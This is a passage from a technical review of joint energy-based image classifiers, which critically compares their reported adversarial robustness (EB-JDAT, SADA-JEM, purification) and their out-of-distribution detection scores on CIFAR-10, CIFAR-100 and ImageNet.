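JEM has more than half the robust accuracy of adversarial training under the L2 limit but less than a tenth under the L-infinity limit, so what one can claim for it depends on the limit chosen. Much of this difference arises because the L-infinity limit of 8/255 allows larger changes, with an L2 distance of up to 1.7. At 4/255, where the maximum L2 distance is about 0.9, JEM's robust accuracy was 42.6%, close to its L2 result. Its 4.28% at 8/255 agrees reasonably well with the 6.4% that Croce and Hein measured.

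The SADA-JEM results are harder to reconcile with each other, because SADA-JEM scored almost the same at L-infinity 8/255 as at L2 0.5. A network with no training against L-infinity attacks should usually do much worse at 8/255, as JEM does, because that limit also allows any L2 change of 0.5 that is spread evenly over at least 254 of the 3,072 pixel values. The two tests probably used different networks, since the accuracies on unaltered images were 95.5% and 96.0%, but this small difference does not explain the similar scores. Jiang and colleagues also report 43.64% for SADA-JEM under PGD, 14 points more than the 29.63% under AutoAttack. Such a large gap suggests that PGD fails partly because the network's gradients are unreliable, and a better attack might reduce accuracy below 29.63%.

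The 41.06% for JEM++ also calls for caution. It is nearly ten times JEM's result, although Yang and Ji had found the two models similar. It is also close to the 44.0% that Croce and Hein measured for the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues, which had only 87.1% accuracy on unaltered images, compared with 93.7% for JEM++. If the figure is correct, the changes in JEM++ gave it nearly the robustness of early adversarial training with a much smaller loss of accuracy. Until someone else tests the network, it seems at least as likely that the figure is an overestimate.

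### Purification with a separate energy function

Other researchers developed the refinement idea into a separate defense called purification. They train an energy-based model on images without labels and place it in front of an ordinary classifier. They run each input through a long Langevin chain, which should remove the attacker's changes while keeping the object recognizable.

The chain needs far more than ten steps for this, and most energy functions cannot keep images realistic for that long. Nijkamp and colleagues found that images that look realistic after a short chain become oversaturated when the chain continues. In *EBM Life Cycle*, Hill, Mitchell and colleagues (2022) trained models whose images stay recognizable for about 2,000 steps, an easier goal than learning a valid density. They ran about 100 steps per update on images from a replay buffer. After each update they replaced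 about 5% of the images with new ones from a pretrained image generator, so a chain lasted 2,000 steps on average. They also lowered the learning rate late in training, so the network changed slowly enough that a chain spread over twenty updates was nearly the same as one long chain under the final network.

Such a defense is hard to test because the attacker would have to backpropagate through more than a thousand noisy steps. Attackers usually approximate the gradient instead, using backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). They run the real purification, compute the classifier's gradient at the purified image, and apply it to the original image as if purification had changed nothing. They also average the gradient over several random runs.

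Purification methods have generally performed poorly under attacks that take the purification into account. PixelDefend, which cleans images with a density model, had 95% accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images but 9% under attacks of size 8/255. ME-Net, which reconstructs images from randomly masked copies, fell from 94% to 15%. Energy-based purification did better, with 54.9% accuracy under attack in an earlier version by Hill, Mitchell and Zhu and 56.7% in the *EBM Life Cycle* version. The latter used 1,500 steps per image, and its accuracy on unaltered images was 79%, far below that of the classifier it protects.

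Hill and colleagues also applied purification to ImageNet at 224 by 224 pixels, with 200 steps per image. It kept 41.8% accuracy against attacks with an L-infinity limit of 2/255, half the usual limit, compared with 43.4% for a fast form of adversarial training. Purification was more accurate on unaltered images, at 68.4% compared with 60.9%.

These figures come from the developers' own attacks, and BPDA uses only an approximate gradient. Accuracy under the best attack may be much lower. The original JEM is a reason for caution, because its refined version had also passed a test with averaged gradients. Even if the robustness is real, the method needs far more computation to classify an image than adversarial training, which adds none at that stage.

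### EB-JDAT: adversarial examples as part of the joint model

Jiang and colleagues put adversarial training inside a JEM instead of relying on the density term to provide robustness. Their method, EB-JDAT (Energy-based Joint Distribution Adversarial Training), describes an image x, an altered version x̃ and a label k with one joint probability:

p(x, x̃, k) = p(k | x̃, x) · p(x̃ | x) · p(x).

The factor p(x) is the usual density term, trained with Langevin sampling. The new factor, p(x̃ | x), is the probability of an altered image x̃ given the original x. For p(k | x̃, x), the network is trained to minimize cross-entropy on adversarial examples, as in ordinary adversarial training.

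They train this factor through a contest over energy:

minimize over the weights the average of max [ E(x̃) − E(x) ],

where the maximum is over all x̃ within the permitted distance of x. If a training image has energy −5 and the attack finds a version with energy −1, the term is 4, and the weight update tries to shrink it. It cannot fall below zero, because x̃ = x is always permitted.

One update on CIFAR-10 works like this:

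1. The program generates contrastive samples with a Langevin chain and computes the gradient of the density term.
2. It perturbs each training image by up to 8/255 and takes five gradient steps toward higher energy.
3. It computes the gradient that narrows the energy gap between these altered images and the originals.
4. It computes the gradient of the cross-entropy on the altered images, adds the three gradients with equal weight and updates the network.

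Jiang and colleagues call the new factor a genuine conditional energy-based model. But training p(x̃ | x) by maximum likelihood would require samples from it, and the program instead uses the highest-energy images it can find. Those are the images this density would make least likely. In effect, the term penalizes the steepest rise in energy around each training image, so it controls the worst case in a way the original density term does not.

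The predicted class can change while the energy stays the same, as with the logits (5, 0, 0) and (0, 5, 0). Controlling the energy is therefore not enough, and training still needs the cross-entropy on adversarial examples.

### Energy gaps between original and attacked images

Jiang and colleagues motivate the method by measuring how far an attack changes the energy of each image.

| Model | Average energy gap | Variance | Accuracy under PGD |
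|---|---|---|---|
| Standard classifier | 10.18 | 3.27 | 0.06% |
| JEM | 5.93 | 7.30 | 7.28% |
| SADA-JEM | 2.66 | 3.83 | 43.64% |
| PGD adversarial training | 1.46 | 0.83 | 55.08% |
| TRADES | 1.01 | 0.45 | 56.10% |
| EB-JDAT | 0.89 | 0.31 | 66.12% |

(TRADES is a form of adversarial training that penalizes differences between the predictions for an image and its altered version.)

Models with a smaller gap are more robust. From this, Jiang and colleagues infer that JEMs are robust because their gap is smaller, and that shrinking it further should make a model more robust.

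The perfect correlation in this table explains less than it seems to. The accompanying plots show the joint energy of an image and its correct label, which is the negative of that label's logit. If the table uses the same energy, the gap is the amount by which the attack lowers that logit, so the attack should fool fewer images when the gap is smaller. The gap also depends on the scale of the logits. Dividing them all by ten would shrink the gap to a tenth without changing any of the classifier's decisions.

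Jiang and colleagues claim that attacks move images into high-energy regions. This need not contradict the earlier finding that attacks lower the energy, because that finding concerns the energy of the image alone and the claim may concern a different type of energy.

### Results of EB-JDAT

EB-JDAT can build on either JEM++ or SADA-JEM. Jiang and colleagues compared both versions with adversarial training methods on the same WRN-28-10 network design, with L-infinity perturbations of up to 8/255. The EB-JDAT figures are averages over three runs on CIFAR-10.

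| Method | Accuracy | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAS-AWP | 87.74% | 60.16% | 55.52% |
| DHAT-CFA | 84.49% | 62.38% | 54.05% |
| EB-JDAT with JEM++ | 90.30% | 64.88% | 64.78% |
| EB-JDAT with SADA-JEM | 90.37% | 68.76% | 66.12% |

The best result was 90.39% accuracy on unaltered images and 66.30% under AutoAttack. Both figures are higher than those of the best adversarial training method in the table, and the AutoAttack figure is higher by more than ten points. It also exceeds the 63.35% of a network trained adversarially on a million extra images from a diffusion model, which Jiang and colleagues estimate took over twenty times as much computing time. On CIFAR-100, the SADA-JEM version reached 35.57% under AutoAttack, compared with 30.93% for the best of the nine adversarial training methods.

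Robustness came with somewhat worse image quality and lower accuracy. The FID was 27.4, compared with 17.4 for SADA-JEM in the same evaluation, and accuracy was more than five points below SADA-JEM's 96.0%.

The ImageNet experiment with EB-JDAT uses only the first 100 of the 1,000 classes and shrinks the photographs to 64 by 64 pixels. EB-JDAT reached 63.0% accuracy and 32.4% under AutoAttack, compared with 61.9% and 24.5% for the best competing method. Jiang and colleagues cite the computation needed for adversarial training on the full dataset, and describe training on complex, high-dimensional data as an unsolved difficulty. Because the experiment uses fewer classes and smaller images, its results are not comparable with DAT's on full ImageNet at 256 pixels.

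### Reasons to doubt the EB-JDAT figures

The paper's introduction reports 68.76% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, but the detailed results list that figure for PGD and about 66% for AutoAttack. The 10.78-point improvement quoted in the same sentence of the introduction also matches the lower number (66.30 − 55.52 = 10.78). The 68.76% appears to be a mistake, and the claimed lead remains after correcting it.

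The ablation raises a deeper question. Jiang and colleagues removed parts of the training objective from the JEM++ version.

| Terms used | Accuracy | AutoAttack | FID | Collapse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification on adversarial examples | 88.95% | 62.96% | 173.5 | Epoch 41 |
| Classification and energy gap | 89.84% | 64.69% | 42.6 | None |
| All three | 90.37% | 64.61% | 39.7 | None |

The EB-JDAT paper describes the first row as standard adversarial training. That row reaches 62.96% before it collapses, more than seven points above every method of that kind in the paper's comparison. Adding the energy gap raises robustness by less than two points, and the density term then adds nothing. Most of EB-JDAT's lead must therefore come from something other than joint modeling. Either this training setup is a much better form of adversarial training than the published ones, or the attacks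 are less effective against networks trained this way.

The results for the separate attacks give some reason to suspect the attacks. In the supplement to *Your Classifier Can Do More*, the four components of AutoAttack leave the JEM++ version with these accuracies:

| Component | Accuracy left |
|---|---|
| PGD variant with cross-entropy | 64.46% |
| PGD variant with the scale-independent loss | 65.29% |
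| FAB | 90.52% |
| Square Attack | 70.72% |

FAB left accuracy essentially unchanged from the level without any attack, about 90.4%. This is unusual. Croce and Hein ran FAB on 28 deterministic CIFAR-10 defenses in L-infinity, and it came within three points of the full AutoAttack on 26 of them. It left accuracy at the level without an attack on only one, a defense whose developers had reported 52.4% robust accuracy and which AutoAttack reduced to 18.5%. FAB also did badly on the original JEM, leaving accuracy at 66.5% when the true robust accuracy was at most 6.4%, so it may simply be unsuited to this family of networks. In that case its failure does not show that the other attacks failed too, but AutoAttack has one fewer working attack to catch what the others miss.

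The order of the first two attacks is also odd. The standard AutoAttack runs the scale-independent loss in targeted form, trying to push each image into nine wrong classes, one at a time. In this form, it lowered accuracy more than the cross-entropy attack on all 28 defenses. Against EB-JDAT, the scale-independent attack was slightly weaker than the cross-entropy attack, possibly because Jiang and colleagues used the untargeted form. Croce and Hein found that switching from untargeted to targeted attacks lowered the measured accuracy by one to six points for most CIFAR-10 defenses, and by up to twelve for some.

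The JEM++ version's result was also only 0.1 points lower under AutoAttack than under PGD. For most other methods in the comparison, the results under the two attacks differed by two to eight points.

The supplement also reports transfer attacks, which use adversarial examples made for another network. They reduced EB-JDAT's accuracy to about 39%, compared with 64% under direct attacks. The transfer attacks probably used a larger perturbation limit, in which case the two figures can't be compared. The supplement doesn't state the limit, but TRADES dropped to 22.6% in the transfer test, whereas Croce and Hein measured 53.1% for a TRADES network under AutoAttack at practically 8/255. If both of the supplement's tests used 8/255, the direct attacks missed a large share of the adversarial examples, because an attacker with full access to the network should do at least as well as one working from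 a different network.

Jiang and colleagues looked for gradient masking in three ways:

- They raised the limit from 4/255 to 8, 16 and 32/255. Accuracy fell from 80.3% to 64.5%, 30.6% and 2.3%, whereas a masked network might stay accurate under very large changes.
- They compared attacks of different lengths. One iteration left 68.4% and fifty left 64.3%, so additional iterations helped the attacker, as they should.
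- They averaged gradients over repeated runs, in case the network depended on randomness. The result at 8/255 was 64.7%, about the same as before.

These checks make severe gradient masking unlikely, but they would not reveal a moderate overestimate of robustness, because all three rely on gradient attacks with similar weaknesses. Attacks on the original JEM used its gradients successfully but still fell far short of the worst case.

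Jiang and colleagues have released their code, so an independent evaluation could settle most of this. It would run the standard AutoAttack, with its targeted attacks, on the full test set at 8/255, and add transfer attacks at the same limit. Running the same tests on the network trained only on adversarial classification would be just as important. If both networks stayed above 60%, the training setup would be a real advance in adversarial training, and the energy terms would mainly stabilize training and let the network generate images. If both fell to around 55%, EB-JDAT would be about as robust as the adversarial training methods it was compared with, though still more accurate on unaltered images.

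## Recognizing out-of-distribution inputs

In the original tests, JEM's density was worse than a standard classifier's confidence at detecting out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs on three of four datasets. OOD detection ought to be the most direct benefit of joint training, because the density term trains a score for how usual an input is, but flagging low-density inputs had already failed badly with other density models.

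### Why low density is an unreliable warning

*Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2018) reports that Glow, the invertible density model, gave SVHN's images of house numbers systematically higher density than CIFAR-10 images after training on CIFAR-10. Grathwohl and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.05 for such a model, meaning that when an SVHN image was paired with a CIFAR-10 image, the SVHN image had the higher density 95% of the time. Training Glow with class labels raised the AUROC only to 0.07. SVHN images also got higher density than the training images when those were faces or ImageNet photographs, but a Glow trained on SVHN did not give CIFAR-10 images higher density than SVHN images.

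One explanation is that the inputs with the highest density need not be typical. For example, a Gaussian with mean zero and variance one in each of 3,072 dimensions, the number of values in a CIFAR-10 image, has its highest density at the origin, where every value is zero. Yet its samples practically always lie about √3072, or 55.4, from the origin. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Reconstruction Error and Typicality-based Penalty* (2022) gives the general distance as σ√d for d dimensions and standard deviation σ. Samples lie there because the volume at that distance is so much larger than near the origin that it outweighs the lower density. The density at the origin is about 10^667 times that of a typical sample, so a detector that flags only low densities would accept the all-zero input as the most normal one possible.

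Nearly all samples from a distribution fall in a region called the typical set. In *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019), Nalisnick and colleagues flag groups of inputs whose average log density is too low or too high to be typical. This test cannot separate familiar from unfamiliar inputs when their densities are similar. For a Glow model trained on CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, the log densities of CelebA, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 images all peak at nearly the same value.

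Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, identify a problem with detection by density that would remain even if a model had learned the density exactly. Density is probability per unit of volume, so it changes when the data are recorded in a way that stretches or squeezes the space. Suppose a brightness x between 0 and 1 has density 2x. A value of 0.9 has density 1.8, and 0.3 has density 0.6. If a file stores x³ instead, no information is lost, but the densities of the same two inputs become 0.74 and 2.22, which reverses their order. Le Lan and Dinh conclude that detection by density relies on strong assumptions that researchers rarely state.

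### The three scores of the original paper

Grathwohl and colleagues tested three scores, all meant to be higher for familiar inputs:

- The log density, log p(x), which ranks inputs by the LogSumExp of their logits.
- The highest class probability, maxₖ p(k | x), which is the classifier's confidence.
- The negative gradient norm, −‖∇ₓ log p(x)‖, which measures how slowly the density changes around the input.

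The third score is meant to address the typicality problem, in which an input has high density but lies outside the typical set. The reasoning is that density must fall quickly around such an input, so a large gradient of the log-density should mark it as out-of-distribution. A standard Gaussian is a counterexample. Its gradient norm at any point equals the distance from the origin, so in 3,072 dimensions it is 0 at the origin and about 55 at a typical sample. The score would therefore rank the all-zero input above every real sample, which is the mistake it was meant to prevent. Whether it works on images has to be tested by experiment.

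The table gives AUROCs for models trained on CIFAR-10. The blends are interpolated CIFAR-10 images.

| Score | Model | SVHN | Blends | CIFAR-100 | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log density | Glow | 0.05 | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| | Du and Mordatch | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| | JEM | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| Highest probability | Standard classifier | 0.93 | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.62 |
| | JEM | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.79 |
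| Negative gradient norm | Glow | 0.95 | 0.27 | 0.46 | 0.29 |
| | Du and Mordatch | 0.84 | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.66 |
| | JEM | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.79 |

JEM's density detected out-of-distribution inputs much better than Glow's, but worse than the standard classifier's confidence on every dataset except CelebA. JEM's own confidence did slightly worse than the standard classifier's on SVHN and the blends, and slightly better on CIFAR-100. Its gradient score did worse on SVHN and CIFAR-100, and better by 0.01 on the blends. All three JEM scores did better on CelebA, a dataset of faces and the only one where the standard classifier did poorly. Almost all the evidence for choosing JEM over a standard classifier for detection therefore comes from CelebA.

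How well JEM detected artificial images depended heavily on the score used. Its density separated uniform noise from CIFAR-10 perfectly, but its confidence had an AUROC of 0.41, worse than guessing. On images with every value set to zero, JEM's density had an AUROC of 0.51 and its confidence 0.84. The standard classifier's confidence had an AUROC of 0.97 on the noise and 0.99 on the all-zero images. Someone using a JEM would have to choose a score before knowing what kind of unfamiliar input to expect.

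### The energy score of a standard classifier

Grathwohl and colleagues compared JEM's density only with the confidence of a standard classifier. They did not report the LogSumExp of that classifier's logits, which requires no joint training. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020) tested this quantity in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* and called it the energy score. With a standard Wide ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, it reached 0.91 on SVHN, 0.87 on CIFAR-100 and 0.78 on CelebA. The same formula gave 0.67, 0.67 and 0.75 with JEM, which had been trained to use it as a density. The two networks differ in more than their training objective, and the standard one was more accurate, but these results show no sign that the density term helped.

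It may seem odd that the score works at all, since cross-entropy ignores the common level of the logits. Liu and colleagues argue that cross-entropy still lowers the energy of the training images, because it raises the correct logit and the LogSumExp depends mostly on the largest one. This can be made exact. If a small training step could adjust the logits directly, it would change the LogSumExp in proportion to

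p_y − Σₖ pₖ²,

where p_y is the probability of the correct class. This quantity is never negative when the correct class already has the highest probability. For the logits 2, 1 and 0, it is 0.155 if the first class is correct and −0.42 if the third is. Training therefore tends to lower the energy of images that the network classifies correctly, which by the end includes nearly all the training images. An unfamiliar image often contains only weak evidence for any class, so its largest logit tends to be smaller.

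This is only a tendency of ordinary training. Liu and colleagues go further and describe the score as theoretically aligned with the density of the inputs, but this alignment holds only for the density that the network's logits define.

The energy score also keeps information that confidence discards. In an example from Liu and colleagues, the network gave almost the same confidence to a CIFAR-10 image (1.0) and an SVHN image (0.99), but their energies were −11.19 and −7.11.

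Across six OOD datasets, how much the score improved on confidence depended on the measure. Liu and colleagues set the threshold so that the detector accepts 95% of familiar images, then measured the share of OOD images it also accepts. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, this false positive rate fell from 51.0% to 33.0%, while the average AUROC rose only from 0.909 to 0.919. AUROC fell on SVHN and on a collection of textures. For a network trained on CIFAR-100, the false positive rate fell from 80.4% to 73.6%, which is still far too high for most uses. They trained only on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, so their results do not show how well the score works with a thousand classes.

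They also fine-tuned the network on auxiliary outliers, photographs from outside the training data, by adding this term to the cross-entropy:

max(0, E(x) − m)² + max(0, m′ − E(x′))²,

where x is a training image, x′ an outlier, and m and m′ are target energies with m below m′. Suppose m is −20 and m′ is −5. A training image with energy −18 adds 4 to the loss, an outlier with energy −8 adds 9, and images already beyond their targets add nothing. Unlike JEM's density term, this one raises the energy of photographs instead of generated samples, and it cannot fall below zero.

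Ten epochs of this fine-tuning reduced the false positive rate on CIFAR-10 from 33.0% to 3.3%, with practically no change in accuracy. Outlier exposure, an older method that trains the network to assign equal probabilities to all classes on the same auxiliary photographs, reached 8.5%. On CIFAR-100, the rate was 47.6% with fine-tuning and 58.1% with outlier exposure. The auxiliary photographs came from 80 Million Tiny Images, also the source of both CIFAR datasets. Liu and colleagues removed the CIFAR images, but many similar pictures must have remained. The fine-tuned CIFAR-10 network's AUROC of 0.94 on CIFAR-100 is therefore weak evidence of how well it detects outliers unlike anything in the auxiliary collection.

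### Later joint models

The table compares the LogSumExp scores of later models trained on CIFAR-10. The results come from Yang and colleagues' work on SADA-JEM and Grathwohl, Kelly and colleagues' work on VERA, except for the two energy score rows, which come from Liu and colleagues.

| Model | SVHN | Blends | CIFAR-100 | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard classifier, energy score | 0.91 | – | 0.87 | 0.78 |
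| The same, fine-tuned on outliers | 0.99 | – | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| JEM | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| JEM++, 20 steps | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.68 | 0.80 |
| VERA | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.73 | 0.33 |
| HDGE | 0.96 | 0.82 | 0.91 | 0.80 |
| SADA-JEM, 5 steps | 0.91 | 0.79 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| SADA-JEM, 10 steps | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| SADA-JEM, 20 steps | 0.98 | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.95 |

SADA-JEM with 20 sampling steps gave the best detection results for joint training. It used no outliers and did better than the standard classifier's energy score on all three datasets where both have results. Its density detected out-of-distribution inputs slightly better than its confidence, whereas confidence was the better detector in the original JEM. More sampling steps improved detection throughout but worsened image quality and robustness to attacks.

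Yang and colleagues attribute the poor results of JEM and JEM++ to data augmentation in the density term. A model that learns the density of cropped and padded images spreads its density over more kinds of image, which makes outliers harder to separate. They point out that VERA and SADA-JEM leave augmentation out and detect outliers better. This is plausible, but VERA still scored only 0.33 on CelebA, which means it usually gave faces a higher density than the training images. SADA-JEM also differs from JEM++ in its sharpness-aware training, and Yang and colleagues did not test the two changes separately for detection. They also did not report the energy score of a standard classifier with sharpness-aware training, which would be the fairest baseline.

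HDGE detected outliers better than JEM on every dataset, even though its contrastive loss, in the ideal case, does not teach the model the density of the inputs. This suggests that a good AUROC from the LogSumExp is not evidence that a model has learned which inputs are common.

### Density, labels or architecture

Elflein, Charpentier and colleagues (2021) tried to separate the possible causes in *On Out-of-distribution Detection with Energy-based Models*. They trained energy-based models with Langevin sampling, VERA and score matching, first without labels and then with various additions. They used CIFAR-10, Fashion-MNIST (small grayscale images of clothing) and two tables of measurements as training data. They tested "natural" outliers, such as images from other datasets, separately from artificial ones, such as noise and constant images.

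They measure average precision, the area under the precision-recall curve, so their numbers can't be compared with AUROCs. With equal numbers of familiar and OOD inputs, random guessing gives about 50%.

Energy-based models trained without labels scored on average between 36% and 63% higher, in relative terms, than the energy score of a standard classifier, but the gap varied widely between kinds of data. On the tabular dataset Segment, the Langevin-trained model scored 98% and the classifier 33%. On natural outliers for CIFAR-10, no method did much better than guessing. The averages over the five datasets were 57% for Langevin sampling, 56% for VERA, 52% for score matching and 56% for both the classifier and Glow. The networks had only ten layers, which may be why the classifier did so much worse than in the tests of Liu and colleagues.

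Elflein and colleagues then tried three changes: adding a cross-entropy term, as in a JEM; training the energy function on the features of a finished classifier instead of on pixels; and adding bottleneck layers, which compress the features to a fifth of their size after each block of the network. The table gives the relative change in average precision for CIFAR-10 with natural outliers.

| Change | Langevin sampling | Score matching | VERA |
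|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy term | −11% | +7% | −1% |
| Classifier features as input | +49% | +54% | +50% |
| Bottlenecks | +20% | +15% | +20% |

Joint training improved detection by 34% to 51% on Fashion-MNIST but did not help consistently on CIFAR-10. Elflein and colleagues report an average gain of about 30% on natural outliers across all the datasets, but joint training reduced the score on artificial outliers by about 12%. They also found that a larger weight on cross-entropy made the density grow exponentially for inputs far from the training data, which makes noise and badly scaled images harder to flag.

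They attribute the results to the kind of features a model learns. When they created noise images of varying smoothness, models trained without labels assigned higher density to smoother images, while smoothness made no difference to the density assigned by a model trained with labels. All sorts of photographs are smooth, so smoothness hardly distinguishes one dataset from another. Labels and bottlenecks push the network to learn features of the objects in the images. On this account, much of the out-of-distribution detection that seems to come from a JEM's density term comes from its labels.

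The gains are probably overstated, because Elflein and colleagues selected their models by performance on OOD validation data. For CIFAR-10, this data came from CelebA and CIFAR-100, which were also among the test sources. But they selected all the energy-based models this way, so the selection does not explain why classifier features helped so much more than a joint objective.

### Training for low confidence: RATIO compared with DAT

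An attacker may alter an OOD image slightly so that the detector accepts it as in-distribution. Augustin and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with AutoAttack and an L2 limit of 1.0, using confidence as the detection score. Averaged over several OOD datasets, the attack reduced the standard classifier's AUROC from 0.94 to 0.02 and the original JEM's from 0.75 to 0.15. With adversarial training alone, the AUROC under attack was 0.57.

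RATIO combines adversarial training with ACET's training on altered auxiliary photographs. Its loss is

L(x + δ, y) + λ · L(x′ + δ′, uniform),

where L is the cross-entropy, x a training image with label y, x′ an auxiliary photograph, and λ the weight of the second term. The attack picks δ to cause a wrong prediction and δ′ to make the network confident. RATIO's average AUROC was 0.95 without an attack and 0.84 with one.

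Yin and colleagues compared RATIO with their own method, DAT, on CIFAR-10, using confidence as the score. Both methods use auxiliary photographs. The second number in each cell is the AUROC after an attack with an L2 limit of 1.0 has altered the OOD images.

| Method | CIFAR-100 | SVHN | Uniform noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| JEM | 0.88 / 0.19 | 0.89 / 0.07 | 0.12 / 0.03 |
| Adversarial training only | 0.88 / 0.64 | 0.96 / 0.83 | 0.85 / 0.79 |
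| DAT | 0.87 / 0.65 | 0.96 / 0.83 | 0.89 / 0.83 |
| RATIO | 0.92 / 0.75 | 0.98 / 0.91 | 1.00 / 1.00 |

DAT was no better than adversarial training at recognizing out-of-distribution natural images, and RATIO was better than both. To test whether DAT's milder augmentation explained the gap, Yin and colleagues trained a version with RATIO's augmentation, but the results on natural images changed little. They attribute the gap to the objectives, since RATIO trains directly for low confidence near outliers. The contrastive images may also contribute, because DAT's attack has no distance limit and can turn an auxiliary photograph into something resembling a training class, so the network trains little on the original photograph.

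DAT's energy was a better detector than its confidence only on noise, where energy scored 0.9995. On SVHN, energy scored 0.80 and confidence scored 0.96. This fits the theoretical result that DAT's ideal energy is the same for all real images and need not be higher for other inputs.

On datasets with more classes, DAT's density term made detection worse. For models trained on CIFAR-100, switching from adversarial training alone to DAT lowered AUROC from 0.87 to 0.83 on unaltered SVHN images and from 0.79 to 0.40 on noise. For a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, AUROC fell from 0.92 to 0.88 on SVHN and from 0.72 to 0.66 on CIFAR-10.

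In Yin and colleagues' tests, RATIO had no advantage on CIFAR-100 either. With SVHN as the OOD dataset, its AUROC was 0.84, lower than that of adversarial training alone. Under attack, DAT scored 0.58, compared with 0.44 for RATIO and 0.49 for adversarial training alone. Augustin and colleagues, however, found that RATIO raised the average AUROC on CIFAR-100 from 0.76 to 0.87. The two papers used different networks and OOD datasets, and neither paper explains the disagreement.

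### Attacks from both sides

An attacker can also alter a familiar image so that the detector rejects it. A car's vision system might then discard an ordinary traffic sign. In *HALO*, Lyons Keenan, Erfani and Leckie (2025) tested both kinds of attack on CIFAR-10 classifiers, with an L-infinity limit of 8/255. Like RATIO, their method uses auxiliary photographs, but it has separate loss terms for correct predictions on unaltered images and for stable predictions under attack. Another term uses a standard classifier's predictions to limit the drop in accuracy.

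The table gives AUROCs with CIFAR-100 as the OOD data. ALOE has the same objective as RATIO, with L-infinity limits instead of L2.

| Method | No attack | OOD images altered | Familiar images altered | Both altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier exposure | 0.91 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| TRADES | 0.72 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.44 |
| ALOE | 0.74 | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.32 |
| HALO | 0.83 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.49 |

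Outlier exposure was the best detector without an attack, but it was useless under attack. HALO was the most robust of the four detectors, but it did no better than guessing when the attacker altered both in-distribution and out-of-distribution images. HALO did better on SVHN, scoring 0.95 without an attack and 0.62 when the attacker altered both.

Lyons Keenan and colleagues argue that making a classifier robust does not make its detector robust. In a two-dimensional example, only a network trained on attacked versions of both the familiar data and the outliers withstood both attacks. The image results are less clear-cut, because TRADES, which trains only the classifier to resist attacks, was more robust on CIFAR-100 than ALOE, which also trains on attacked outliers.

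The main detection results use PGD with 40 steps, along with two supplementary attacks that do not use the network's gradients. The figures for HALO and its competitors may therefore be too high, as the first PGD results for the original JEM were.
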